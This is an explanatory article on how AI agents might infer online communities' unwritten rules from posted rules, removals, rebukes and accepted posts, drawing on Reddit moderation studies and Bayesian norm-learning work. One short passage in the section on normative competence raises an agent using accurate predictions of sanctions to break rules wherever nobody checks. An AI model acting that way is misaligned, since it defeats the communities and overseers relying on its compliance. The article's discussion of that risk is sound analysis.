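# How AI agents can infer a community's unwritten rules before acting in it

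## What unwritten rules are and why an agent has to infer them

An unwritten rule is one that a group enforces but hasn't stated, or hasn't stated precisely enough for an outsider to follow. Forums, encyclopedias, software projects and workplaces all have such rules, and newcomers learn many of them by watching others and making mistakes. An AI agent (an AI system that posts, edits or submits code as well as answering questions) also has to learn these rules when it joins a group.

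On Reddit, a discussion site made up of many separately run forums, moderators in r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool would probably delete a comment that asks whether Kenyan coffee is the best in the world and links to a coffee blog. Moderators in most of the site's other large forums would probably leave it up. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) drew this contrast in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* from about 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 popular forums removed in 2016 and 2017. They trained a separate text classifier for each forum, then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate what each forum's moderators would have done with it. The contrast is therefore a prediction, since nobody posted the same comment in both groups of forums.

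Posted rules often leave a newcomer unsure what is allowed. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), a study of 67,545 rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, gives "Limit self-promotion" as an example of a rule on advertising. A newcomer can't tell from that wording whether one link is allowed, or whether a link that answers someone's question counts as promotion.

### Norms, house rules, regularities and sanctions

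A norm is a shared view of what conduct is acceptable, which members uphold by how they respond to breaches. A sanction is any response that penalises a breach, such as a removal, revert, rejection, ban, rebuke or silence. A house rule is a rule, written or unwritten, that one community enforces. A regularity is something members commonly do without penalising those who don't.

A norm also differs from a physical or technical limit in that an agent can break it. In the simulated world of *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent can always carry out a forbidden move, but a red X then appears on the agent for everyone to see. Reddit's software likewise accepts the coffee link, and the newcomer finds out only afterwards that it is unwelcome in the forum.

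Members' behavior is a poor guide to the rules they enforce. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group whose norm is to put a smiley face in every message. One member also writes in lowercase, and another uses a lot of exclamation marks. A newcomer who copies all three has learned one norm and two personal quirks. Keeping up the quirks takes effort, and can use up space when messages have a length limit. Copying members' incidental habits along with, or instead of, the rules they enforce is called over-imitation.

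Even common behavior can break a community's rules. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) reports that users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, often post thank-you comments, which moderators usually delete as clutter. An agent that counted only how often people posted these comments would conclude that they were welcome.

### How four kinds of community enforce their rules

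Reddit has over 100,000 active forums, or subreddits, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). The founder of a subreddit runs it with volunteer moderators they appoint (*The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, 2025). Moderators can delete posts and comments, warn users and ban them. Many also use AutoModerator, a bot that removes or flags content matching patterns they have set. Some teams are very large, such as that of r/science, which had more than 1,500 moderators for 34.3 million members in May 2025 (*Language, Place, and Social Media*, 2026). Ordinary members vote comments up or down, which changes how prominently the site displays them.

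*Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes three layers of written rules that apply to a Reddit comment: the company's user agreement and content policy, a site-wide etiquette guide written by users, called Reddiquette, and any rules that a subreddit's moderators may add, usually in a sidebar. Even with all three, users can't always predict what moderators will remove. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) cites a comment praising Linux, with a smiley, that moderators removed from r/Windows10 as trolling. The wording was inoffensive, and the comment caused offence only because of where it was posted.

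Wikipedia lets almost anyone change almost any article, and its software keeps the earlier versions. An editor who objects to a change can revert it (restore the previous version), often leaving a one-line reason in the page's history. If the two sides still disagree, they argue on the article's talk page, citing policies and guidelines that editors wrote. Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can lock a page or block an account.

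Many software projects take outside contributions through pull requests. A contributor changes a copy of the code and asks the project's maintainers to merge the change into the original. Automated tests often run first. Then one or more maintainers read the change and comment on it, which is called code review. They may merge the change, ask for revisions or close the request. They may also leave it unanswered, and the contributor has to guess whether they have decided against the change or haven't gotten to it yet.

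Workplaces seldom keep a comparable public record. Li and colleagues describe a new employee at a care home who must learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel may be changed, and how residents line up for snacks. No document covers these rules. The employee learns them from colleagues' corrections and disapproving looks, including those directed at others.

### Why the rules stay unwritten

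A community has too many norms to write down. Wynn and colleagues point out that almost every act falls under some norm, including norms that permit things. Allowing people to choose their own books is as much a norm as banning blasphemous ones. Norms also change, sometimes within a single series of interactions, so any list would soon start to go out of date.

A community's members are badly placed to list its unwritten rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that many norms are invisible to the people who follow them, who see them simply as the way things are done. According to *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026), r/autism and r/lgbt have no formal topic restrictions, but implicit norms narrow what people discuss there.

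Even when a rule is written down, its wording rarely captures how the group applies it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a judge applying a numerical speed limit still has to ask whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. "Be civil" is much less specific, and Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding the Rule Book* that subreddits with the same civility norm tolerate different kinds of personal remark.

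Some rules are also arbitrary, so an agent can't infer them from the group's purpose. Moderators of r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support a claim, although Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no written rule against it. Given the forum's purpose, a sensible newcomer would have guessed that sources were welcome.

### Silly rules and what they reveal

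Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules from silly rules. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else, while obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, gives nobody else any material benefit. They chose the word "silly" for its shock value and stress that the people who live under silly rules may care about them intensely.

Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned the craft by observation, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would stop smoking the feathers and so break a rule. The best evidence that these practices are rules is how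 the others treat the one man who departs from them. His arrows are 2.3 metres long and have brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

The paper explains silly rules as a source of information about whether a group enforces its rules. Belonging to a group is worthwhile only if bystanders will step in when someone breaks an important rule, and members may have few chances to see whether they do. Silly rules give them more chances to see this, with little burden on the group.

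In the model, each encounter has a potential victim, a bystander and a potential rule-breaker, who obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way. Ignoring the small loss that punishers take to signal their type, members benefit from belonging to the group when more than half of it are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it as α/(α + β), adding one to α for every punisher they meet and one to β for every non-punisher.

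A settled member might start with α = 30 and β = 20, an estimate of 0.60. One encounter with a non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 0.59. But if some shock destroys the member's confidence, the same 0.60 might rest on α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. A single bad encounter then lowers it to 0.40, and the member has reason to quit a group that is in fact sound. Frequent low-stakes encounters let members correct such errors before they do much harm.

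Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members. While members were confident, silly rules only made them worse off. After the shock to confidence, when signalling was only a small burden, about three quarters of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of encounters survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers fell to 0.4, which made members better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to simulated agents that learn by trial and reward, and found that silly rules helped them learn both to enforce and to comply.

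The argument depends heavily on the model's assumption that a punisher punishes every breach, so a bystander's reaction to a silly breach shows how they would react to a serious one. Real moderators may be strict about post titles but lax about harassment. A newcomer who sees a mislabelled post removed within minutes learns that somebody is watching, but learns less about how the forum handles abuse.

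The distinction between important and silly rules is still useful to an agent that moves between groups. Important rules tend to differ between groups only for a reason, while silly ones can differ arbitrarily. Caution about harassment should therefore carry over from one forum to the next, but the tagging scheme probably will not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have an agent compromise on the silly rules first if it cannot satisfy every rule at once.

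### Normative competence

An agent that cannot look up or deduce the local rules has to learn them from how people behave. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this normative competence. They define it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly.

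Attribution looks like the hardest of these. Suppose an agent's comment contains a link, a joke and a personal story, and it disappears without explanation. The cause might be any one of them, the combination, or the topic. The agent needs to know whether moderators would have removed the comment without the link, and it can't tell that from a single removal. It might be able to tell from other people's comments, if some with links stayed up. Current models do this unreliably. The best one that Li and colleagues tested completed its task without a breach in 55.3% of trials.

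Most methods of aligning AI systems set the target before the system enters a community. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Constitutional AI trains it against a written list of principles. Pluralistic alignment aims to represent the range of values in a population instead of a single average, but Wynn and colleagues object that it still treats those values as fixed in time. A target set in advance can miss a particular community's rules. In the coffee link example, a model that had learned the average practice of Reddit's large forums would post the link, and r/videos would delete it.

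That is no reason to discard the older methods, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself calls worth pursuing. Kim and colleagues, using Park and colleagues' data, attribute about 70% of violations to widely recognised misconduct such as incivility, hate speech and spam, which a general-purpose model already identifies as inappropriate. An agent has to infer the remaining norms from the community itself, along with what that community means by words like "spam".

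Competence does not guarantee good conduct either, because an agent could use accurate predictions of sanctions to break rules wherever nobody checks. The essay therefore uses a separate term, normative compliance, for following a community's rules on principle. It also borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether an act deserves blame, even if nobody would actually blame the agent.

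### Precision, recall and F1

Much of the research on local rules tests a classifier, a program that predicts which comments moderators would remove, and reports its accuracy in three numbers. Suppose moderators removed five of ten comments. The classifier flags six comments, including four of the five that moderators removed.

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that moderators did remove: 4/6, or 0.67.
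- Recall is the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged: 4/5, or 0.80.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. It stays low if either number is low.

An F1 score means little without a baseline. A classifier that had learned nothing and flagged all ten comments would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The classifiers behind the coffee-link case had an average F1 of 0.714, also on samples that were half removed and half kept. Their classification of any one comment is therefore not very reliable, though patterns across many thousands of comments are somewhat more reliable.

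Precision also depends on the share of comments that moderators remove. Kim and colleagues note that Reddit moderators typically remove only about 5%. If the ten-comment classifier were given 1,000 comments at that rate, it would catch 40 of the 50 that moderators removed and wrongly flag 380 of the other 950, or two in five. Its precision would drop from 0.67 to just under 0.10. An agent that obeyed every flag would hold back nine or ten acceptable comments for each breach it avoided.

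## Collecting evidence: posted rules, removals and ordinary conduct

An agent can read most of the evidence of a community's rules before posting anything. Posted rules are the natural place to start, since moderators write them for newcomers. Explanations, removals and rebukes show how the community responds to particular breaches. Ordinary posts that drew no objection are the most plentiful evidence, but also the hardest to interpret.

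### Posted rules

Many communities post no rules. Fiesler and colleagues sampled 1,000 subreddits from Reddit's 10,000 most active in November 2016 and found that 523 had rules of their own, about seven each on average. They then trained a classifier to recognise from a subreddit's description whether it had rules, and used it to identify rules in 23,752 of the top 100,000, or about a quarter. This share is probably lower than in the sample because the larger set includes many small or inactive subreddits. In the sample, 79% of subreddits about writing and 78% of those about art had rules, compared with only 6% of those that served as a private space for a few friends.

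The researchers sorted the 3,789 rules in their sample into 24 overlapping types. Some cover conduct that is unwelcome in most places, such as harassment, hate speech and publishing personal information. Others cover the mechanics of taking part, including formatting, images, reposts, spoilers and voting. A posted list is most useful for the mechanics, because an agent can't guess them from general good manners.

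Subreddits' written rules have grown since Reddit's early years. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) examines 10,183 archived copies of rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, dating from January 2011 to July 2023. A language model sorted the rules into 12 categories, agreeing with the majority of three human coders on 67% of a test sample. Grouping the rulebooks by the categories they contained gave seven types. The lightest type, which has few rules of any kind, accounted for 37–51% of the subreddits whose first archived rules date from 2011 to 2013. Later communities increasingly started with a ready-made set, usually about civility or about topic and format.

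Existing communities also tended to add rules. Moves from a lighter type of rulebook to a heavier one outnumbered moves the other way by 1,160 to 796. The paper calls this trend irreversible, which seems too strong, since about 41% of the moves were towards lighter regulation. Size was the most consistent predictor of new rules. Larger subreddits were more likely to adopt every kind of rule the researchers examined, whether or not related subreddits had it.

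An old copy of a rulebook can be badly out of date. Van Koevering and colleagues counted 2,691 cases in which the mix of categories in a rulebook changed by at least half between consecutive archived copies. Relative to how common they were, rules about harassment and staying on topic changed least, and rules about enforcement changed most. A language model may have learned a subreddit's rules from text that is years old, so an agent should read the current rules page even when it already seems to know the forum.

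An agent should check a community's posted rules for any about AI. *AI Rules?* (2024) tracked such rules by crawling more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Van Koevering and colleagues describe rules on AI use as spreading rapidly. Such a rule could settle whether an agent may post in a forum at all, and if it may not, the other rules are irrelevant.

Posted rules are misleading mainly because they are incomplete. Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred from removed comments had no counterpart in the written rules. An agent that treats the list as complete will break unwritten rules while believing it has complied. Some posted rules are also unclear to outsiders, such as an archived one that reads, in full, "Microsoft Monday Violation". Moderators may also have stopped applying a rule that is still posted.

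### Moderators' explanations

Moderators sometimes give a reason when they remove a post, which links a rule to a particular case and spares readers from guessing which feature of the post was the problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reproduce a typical notice from the AutoModerator bot. From it, a newcomer can learn that submissions must be direct links to images on one of three named hosting sites, and how to get such a link.

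Automatic notices can also give a false idea of the norm behind them. If a bot reacts to a word on a banned list, an agent that learns only which words trigger it might conclude that an insult is acceptable once reworded.

Bots remove many comments before anyone can learn from them. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied political subreddits where moderators had removed about 1.4 million comments in 11 months. They couldn't recover 57% of these, and more than 90% of the missing comments had disappeared within 30 seconds of posting, probably because bots removed them. The public record therefore lacks most of the breaches that a bot can recognise. An agent may have to learn about them from the posted rules, or from the notice it receives after making the mistake.

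### Removed comments

When moderators remove a comment on Reddit, the placeholder "[removed]" replaces it, while a comment deleted by its author is replaced by "[deleted]". A newcomer can therefore see that moderators removed a comment, but can't read it unless somebody saved the text beforehand.

From May 2016 to March 2017, Chandrasekharan and colleagues recorded public Reddit comments as they appeared, then requested each one again a day later to see which had been removed. They found about 4.6 million removals. They discarded about 100,000 comments written by AutoModerator and just over a million replies to removed comments. Moderators often remove everything beneath an offending comment, so many of those replies may have broken no rule. An agent that compiles its own record should also leave out such replies, or it will mistake innocent remarks for breaches. After the researchers restricted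 the data to English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals, 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits remained.

They then worked from individual removals to norms:

1. They put the predictions of the 100 subreddit classifiers in a table, with a row for each subreddit and a column for each removed comment.
2. They grouped subreddits with similar rows, meaning those whose moderators would probably remove the same comments. This produced ten groups. Six contained between 3 and 43 subreddits, and four contained only one.
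3. To find norms shared across the platform, they picked out comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. To find local norms, they ranked comments by how much more often classifiers inside a group would remove them than classifiers outside it, and kept the top 1%.
4. Software sorted the chosen comments into topics according to their vocabulary. Three people each read ten comments per topic, wrote down which norm they seemed to break, and then compared answers.

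The researchers identified eight macro norms that moderators enforce across nearly all of the platform, 21 meso norms enforced across a group of communities, and 15 micro norms enforced in a single community.

| Level | Where moderators enforce it | Examples of what they remove |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, pornographic links, criticism of moderators |
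| Meso | 22 subreddits, many of them strict, such as r/science and r/AskHistorians | Jokes, personal reactions, small talk |
| Meso | Six subreddits, mostly about games | Links to illegal live streams, personal anecdotes |
| Meso | r/churning, r/NSFW_GIF, r/pokemontrades and r/nosleep | Comments that only acknowledge a good point |
| Micro | r/AskReddit | References to films and television |
| Micro | r/askscience | High-school-level science theories, diet advice |
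| Micro | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | Guesses about other people's motives, comments that merely agree |

Subreddits in the same group often have little else in common; the largest group includes r/nba, r/depression, r/politics and r/aww. An agent that knows the rules of one sports forum can't assume that moderators of another will remove the same things. Written rules follow subject matter somewhat more closely. Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits with similar descriptions were slightly more likely to adopt each other's rules about content, such as bans on politics or off-topic posts, but slightly less likely to adopt those about personal conduct.

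The macro norms are the most reliable of these findings. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) lowered the threshold from 96 classifiers to 85 and found essentially the same eight norms. An agent still needs local knowledge to apply some of them. One norm prohibits comments that oppose the prevailing view of Donald Trump, which differs between subreddits. The same comment could break this norm in r/The_Donald and be welcome in r/hillaryclinton, both of which were in the data.

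The local norms are much less certain. The three readers couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics, partly because they were outsiders reading comments without the surrounding conversation. Some of the labels they agreed on also look doubtful. For r/creepyPMs, a support forum, they list "showing lack of confidence in one's own position" as a violation, but the example is a commenter insisting that someone has misquoted them, which looks more like arguing. For r/askscience, the example given for a high-school science theory is a long story about a prank with a car battery. Moderators could just as well have removed it as a personal anecdote, which the forum's written rules forbid.

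The way the researchers selected comments adds to the doubt, because they looked for those on which one subreddit's classifier disagreed most sharply with the other 99. Some of those disagreements will reflect an unusual norm, but others will be classifier errors. An agent that finds a micro norm this way should treat it as a guess until a posted rule, an explanation or further removals support it.

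Removals also don't reveal norms that nobody breaks, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms. If nobody has ever posted spoilers in a television forum, its removal record can't show whether spoilers are allowed.

### Rebukes from other members

Any member can object to a comment, and the objection usually stays visible beside the comment. A newcomer can read both, so an objection is easier to learn from than a removal that leaves only "[removed]".

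However, people who are rebuked seldom back down. In *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined challenges in five Reddit communities between 2018 and 2021, counting any reply that contested an earlier comment with a phrase such as "source?" or "that's wrong". The original commenter returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases, but the researchers detected a direct reply that clarified, apologised or conceded in only 2.6%. Their method missed about half of such replies, but even double that figure would be small. A newcomer will therefore read many objections without finding out whether the person challenged accepted them.

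An objection may express one member's taste rather than a norm the community shares, and some rebukes break norms themselves. Telling people that they are too sensitive is on the list of macro norm violations, and moderators in the largest group of subreddits also removed criticism of other users' opinions. Votes don't reliably show whether the community agrees with an objection. Rajadesingan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.028) between the score of a comment in a political subreddit and how toxic it was. An objection is better evidence if several members make it independently or a moderator supports it.

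### Rebukes among AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people can only read. An agent that joins has to learn the local rules mainly from other agents. Two studies of the forum's first weeks, in January and February 2026, looked at whether members correct each other.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found recurring kinds of post in 130 of the 189 communities that had enough posts to analyse. The paper treats these patterns as norms, but recurrence alone doesn't show that a norm exists.

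The study's evidence on complaints is more useful. A scheme for trading tokens flooded the forum with machine-readable posts, which made up 57% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached. A newcomer who read them could learn that many members considered the token posts spam.

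Agents on Moltbook seldom responded when someone challenged their comments. Zhang and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with five on Reddit, matching them by topic where they could. The original author returned to the discussion after 1.2% of the 1,006 challenges on Moltbook, compared with 40.9% of challenges on Reddit. The researchers detected no clarification, apology or concession from the agents. Moltbook conversations were also much flatter, with 6.4% of comments replying to another comment, compared with 66.3% on Reddit.

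These findings are compatible, because complaining about blatant spam in a separate post is different from correcting a particular member. For a newcomer, the lack of apologies may matter less than the lack of rebukes, since an unanswered rebuke still shows what somebody objected to. The researchers detected roughly one challenge for every 93 comments, out of about 93,600 in the five Moltbook communities. That count leaves out objections addressed directly to a post, but it includes disputes about facts, so rebukes about local conduct must be rarer still. Moltbook's early members probably gave a newcomer enough evidence to avoid the worst offences, but little that would help in learning a subtle rule. Neither study tested whether newcomers learned from this evidence.

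The agents' failure to respond may be due more to their setup than to the models' abilities. In a supplementary test by Zhang and colleagues, the same model made substantially more clarifications and concessions when it was explicitly shown the challenge, so an agent on Moltbook that ignored a rebuke may never have seen it.

### Accepted posts and silence

An agent can fit in by matching the usual length, tone and format of posts that stay up. To find out whether a feature such as a tag is compulsory, it can look for a post that lacks the feature and see what happened to that post.

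It is also risky to assume that whatever stays up is allowed. The enforcement rate, which is the share of breaches that draw a visible sanction, appears to be low on Reddit. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many breaches of the eight macro norms moderators had missed in 97 of the 100 subreddits from the earlier study. The other three no longer existed.

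The researchers trained a new classifier for each subreddit and ran a sample of surviving comments through all of them. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would remove it. Paid annotators, three per comment, then judged whether a sample of the flagged comments broke a macro norm, and about one in five did. The researchers also checked unflagged comments, found that about 1% broke a macro norm, and used both figures to estimate the total.

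By one estimate, 6.25% of surviving comments from 2016–17 broke a macro norm, as did 4.28% of those from the last three weeks of December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the breaches in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one. Removal rates varied widely by type of breach. In 2016–17, moderators removed 34.5% of comments with pornographic links but only 4.1% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs.

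The true enforcement rate is probably higher than these figures, for two reasons. Park and colleagues counted only removals, so a breach that drew a rebuke or a ban but stayed up counted as unpunished. Their annotators also applied the same eight norms everywhere, although some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments. In r/EnoughTrumpSpam, for instance, an estimated 14.3% of surviving comments were breaches, but inflammatory remarks about Trump may have been acceptable to its members. Even if the true rate were four times the 2020 estimate, most breaches would go unpunished.

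A surviving post is therefore weak evidence of permission, and an agent can calculate how weak if it can estimate the enforcement rate. That estimate has to be specific to the norm and the forum. The study covers only macro norms, so the rate for a micro norm, such as r/AskReddit's objection to Wikipedia links, could be different. Forums also differ widely, with an estimated 0.9% of surviving comments breaking a macro norm in r/AskHistorians and 14.5% in r/politics. Subreddits with more moderators per comment tended to have fewer surviving breaches, so survival is probably stronger evidence in a closely moderated forum. It is weakest in the first day, when most removals take place.

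Other members' reactions barely distinguish breaches from other comments. In the 2016–17 sample, breaches that stayed up received an average of 2.0 replies, compared with 1.9 for other comments. Their average score was lower, at 7.3 against 10.3, but still well above zero. An agent that treated a positive score as approval would often imitate comments that moderators would have removed if they had seen them.

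Silence is even harder to interpret. A post may get no reply because it broke a rule, was dull, or went unseen. In the Moltbook data that Feng and colleagues collected, 65.6% of posts received no comments. Before an agent treats silence as a sanction, it needs to know how often acceptable posts in the same community go unanswered.

### What human newcomers learn before their first comment

Despite these difficulties, people often fit in from the start. Rajadesingan and colleagues studied 65 political subreddits between April 2017 and February 2018. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google subsidiary's classifier that estimates whether people would find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. Each subreddit's toxicity level stayed steady for at least three months and differed from the average for political subreddits by more than two percentage points.

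A subreddit might keep its distinctive level as new people arrive because it attracts people who already behave that way, or because only those people stay. Newcomers might also adjust before their first comment, or learn from the reactions they get afterwards. The researchers separated these explanations by comparing different sets of comments. They measured a person's behaviour elsewhere using comments in other political subreddits from the month before that person joined.

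| Explanation | Comparison | Movement towards the norm in r/NeutralPolitics (percentage points) | Average movement per point of difference, all 65 subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People who joined, against people who didn't, based on their comments elsewhere | 2.9 | 0.284 |
| Learning before the first comment | Joiners' first comments, against their own earlier comments elsewhere | 13.2 | 0.591 |
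| Selective retention | First comments of joiners who posted again, against those of joiners who didn't | 0.8 | 0.098 |
| Later learning | All first-month comments of joiners who posted again, against their first comments | −0.7 | About 0 |

In r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with an average of 22.2% across political subreddits. Newcomers had closed most of that 18-point gap by their first comment there. The effects of which newcomers stayed and what they learned later were too small to distinguish from chance. But in the month after joining, newcomers were as toxic in other political subreddits as they had been before.

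Newcomers also adjusted towards more toxic behavior. In r/uncensorednews, where toxicity was 14.3 points above average, their first comments were 10.4 points more toxic than their earlier comments elsewhere. This helps rule out that bots created the effect by deleting rude first comments before the researchers could see them. It also shows a risk in designing agents to fit in, because an agent that adapted in the same way would become ruder in a rude forum.

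The study doesn't show how members learned, because the researchers had no record of what people read before posting. They may have read the rules, watched other members for months or noticed removals. Some may have copied the style of the comments they were replying to. Everyone in the comparison already knew how Reddit worked, because they had to have commented in another political subreddit during the previous month.

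Toxicity is also unusually easy to observe, since a few comments can show whether people in a forum insult each other. Rajadesingan and colleagues expect other norms to take longer to learn, such as those of r/nosleep, a forum for stories that commenters must treat as true. A newcomer there would see readers responding to impossible events with apparent sincerity. To comment acceptably, the newcomer would have to work out that the readers are pretending together, and that asking whether a story really happened would break the rules.

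## Turning observations into a rule

The evidence an agent collects usually fits more than one rule. Suppose members of a forum have promoted their own blogs in twenty-one posts, and moderators have removed one of them. The forum may allow self-promotion, in which case the removal was a mistake. It may ban self-promotion but seldom enforce the ban, or ban it only for new accounts. All three explanations are consistent with the record, so the agent has to estimate how probable the record would be under each.

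### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to make this comparison. An agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives a rule before looking at the community's record. It then works out the likelihood, which is the probability of that record if the rule were in force. Together they give the posterior, the probability of the rule in light of the record. With a vertical bar for "given", the formula is:

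P(rule | record) = P(record | rule) × P(rule) / P(record)

P(record) is the same for every candidate rule, so to compare two rules, the agent only needs to multiply the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Take the twenty surviving posts first, and suppose the forum either bans self-promotion or allows it. Assume moderators remove 5% of the posts that break a ban, which is close to what Park and colleagues estimated for Reddit's most widely shared norms in 2016–17. Each post has a 95% chance of surviving under a ban, so all twenty survive with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If the forum allows self-promotion and moderators remove 0.1% of acceptable posts by accident, all twenty survive with probability 0.98. That is less than three times the probability under a ban. An agent that began 80% confident of a ban, perhaps because of a posted rule about self-promotion,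 would still be 59% confident after finding twenty apparent counterexamples.

A single removal is much stronger evidence. Its probability is 5% under a ban and 0.1% without one, so it favours a ban by 50 to 1. Even with the twenty survivors included, the evidence favours a ban by 18 to 1.

If moderators remove 90% of breaches instead, the same posts support a different conclusion:

| What the agent finds | If moderators remove 5% of breaches | If moderators remove 90% of breaches |
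|---|---|---|
| One post survives | 1.05 to 1 for "allowed" | 10 to 1 for "allowed" |
| Twenty posts survive | 2.7 to 1 for "allowed" | About 10^20 to 1 for "allowed" |
| One post disappears | 50 to 1 for a ban | 900 to 1 for a ban |
| Twenty survive and one disappears | 18 to 1 for a ban | About 10^17 to 1 for "allowed" |

The odds of 10^17 to 1 are unreliable because the calculation treats the twenty posts as independent, but they might all have gone up while the only active moderator was on holiday. It also considers only two possibilities, a total ban and no ban.

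The 50 to 1 ratio is also fragile because it assumes that moderators removed the post either for self-promotion or by accident, and posts disappear for many other reasons. If the post had a 5% chance of removal for some unrelated fault, which is about the usual removal rate for Reddit comments, its probability of removal would be 5% without a ban and 9.75% with one. An unexplained removal would then favour the ban by slightly less than 2 to 1, and the agent would need about six of them to reach 50 to 1. One removal where the moderator names the link as the reason could be as strong evidence as all six.

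A ban on self-promotion also deters people from posting it, so the number of self-promoting posts is evidence of whether a ban exists. Suppose such posts make up 4% of the total in forums that allow them and 1% in forums that don't. The probability of finding none in 100 posts is then 0.37 under a ban and 0.017 without one. An agent that reads 100 posts and finds no self-promotion therefore has evidence favouring a ban by about 22 to 1, even if it hasn't seen a single removal. But people may have other reasons not to do something. For example, members of a forum for identifying insects may have nothing to promote.

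### Learning norms from what others avoid

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that infer norms this way without seeing any sanctions. The agents live in a small world of apple orchards beside a river. They gain reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Markings show which land belongs to whom, and each agent's appearance shows its role, such as farmer or cleaner.

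The learner assumes that everyone else is pursuing their own interests within a shared set of norms. If an agent walks past apples that it would gain by eating, a norm against taking them would explain why. To evaluate a possible norm, the learner works out how well each available action would serve an agent who obeyed it, and treats better actions as exponentially more probable. The norm's likelihood is the probability this assigns to the action the agent took.

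Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the learner 68 candidate norms, each a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids an action in specified circumstances, such as entering a patch with apples on someone else's land. An obligation requires a task to be done by a deadline once a trigger occurs. For example, cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Three experienced agents followed five of these norms, and the learner had 300 steps to work out which.

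The learner reached at least 95% confidence in 83% of the norms in force, on average over 13 runs. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and reward needed millions of steps. But the new learner's precision was only 0.32, so about two thirds of the norms it inferred weren't in force. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision fell to 0.06.

Some of the false norms came from mistaking circumstances for rules. The experienced agents never moved while the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept it from getting that dirty. The learner concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Other false norms came from a shortcut in the calculation. The learner updated its belief in each candidate separately, so evidence for one pollution threshold also raised its confidence in similar thresholds. A full calculation would have shown that one norm was enough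 to explain the behaviour.

The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaner around the orchard. The learner treated these failures as evidence that no such duty existed, and after 300 steps its confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4. An agent could make the same mistake in a software project whose overworked maintainers often break their own rule about testing.

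For a newcomer, missing an obligation is usually worse than believing in a false prohibition. An agent that wrongly thinks it may not post on Sundays loses a few opportunities, while one that doesn't know it must credit photographers will break the rule the first time it posts a picture. Obligations were also harder to learn. In a second experiment, untrained agents replaced those that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when each agent lived for 600. A new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they abandoned duties halfway through.

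Agents that expect to find norms can also create them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners tried out candidate norms, took each other's behaviour as evidence and eventually agreed on a set. Many of these norms served no purpose. A forum of such agents could end up with rules that nobody intended.

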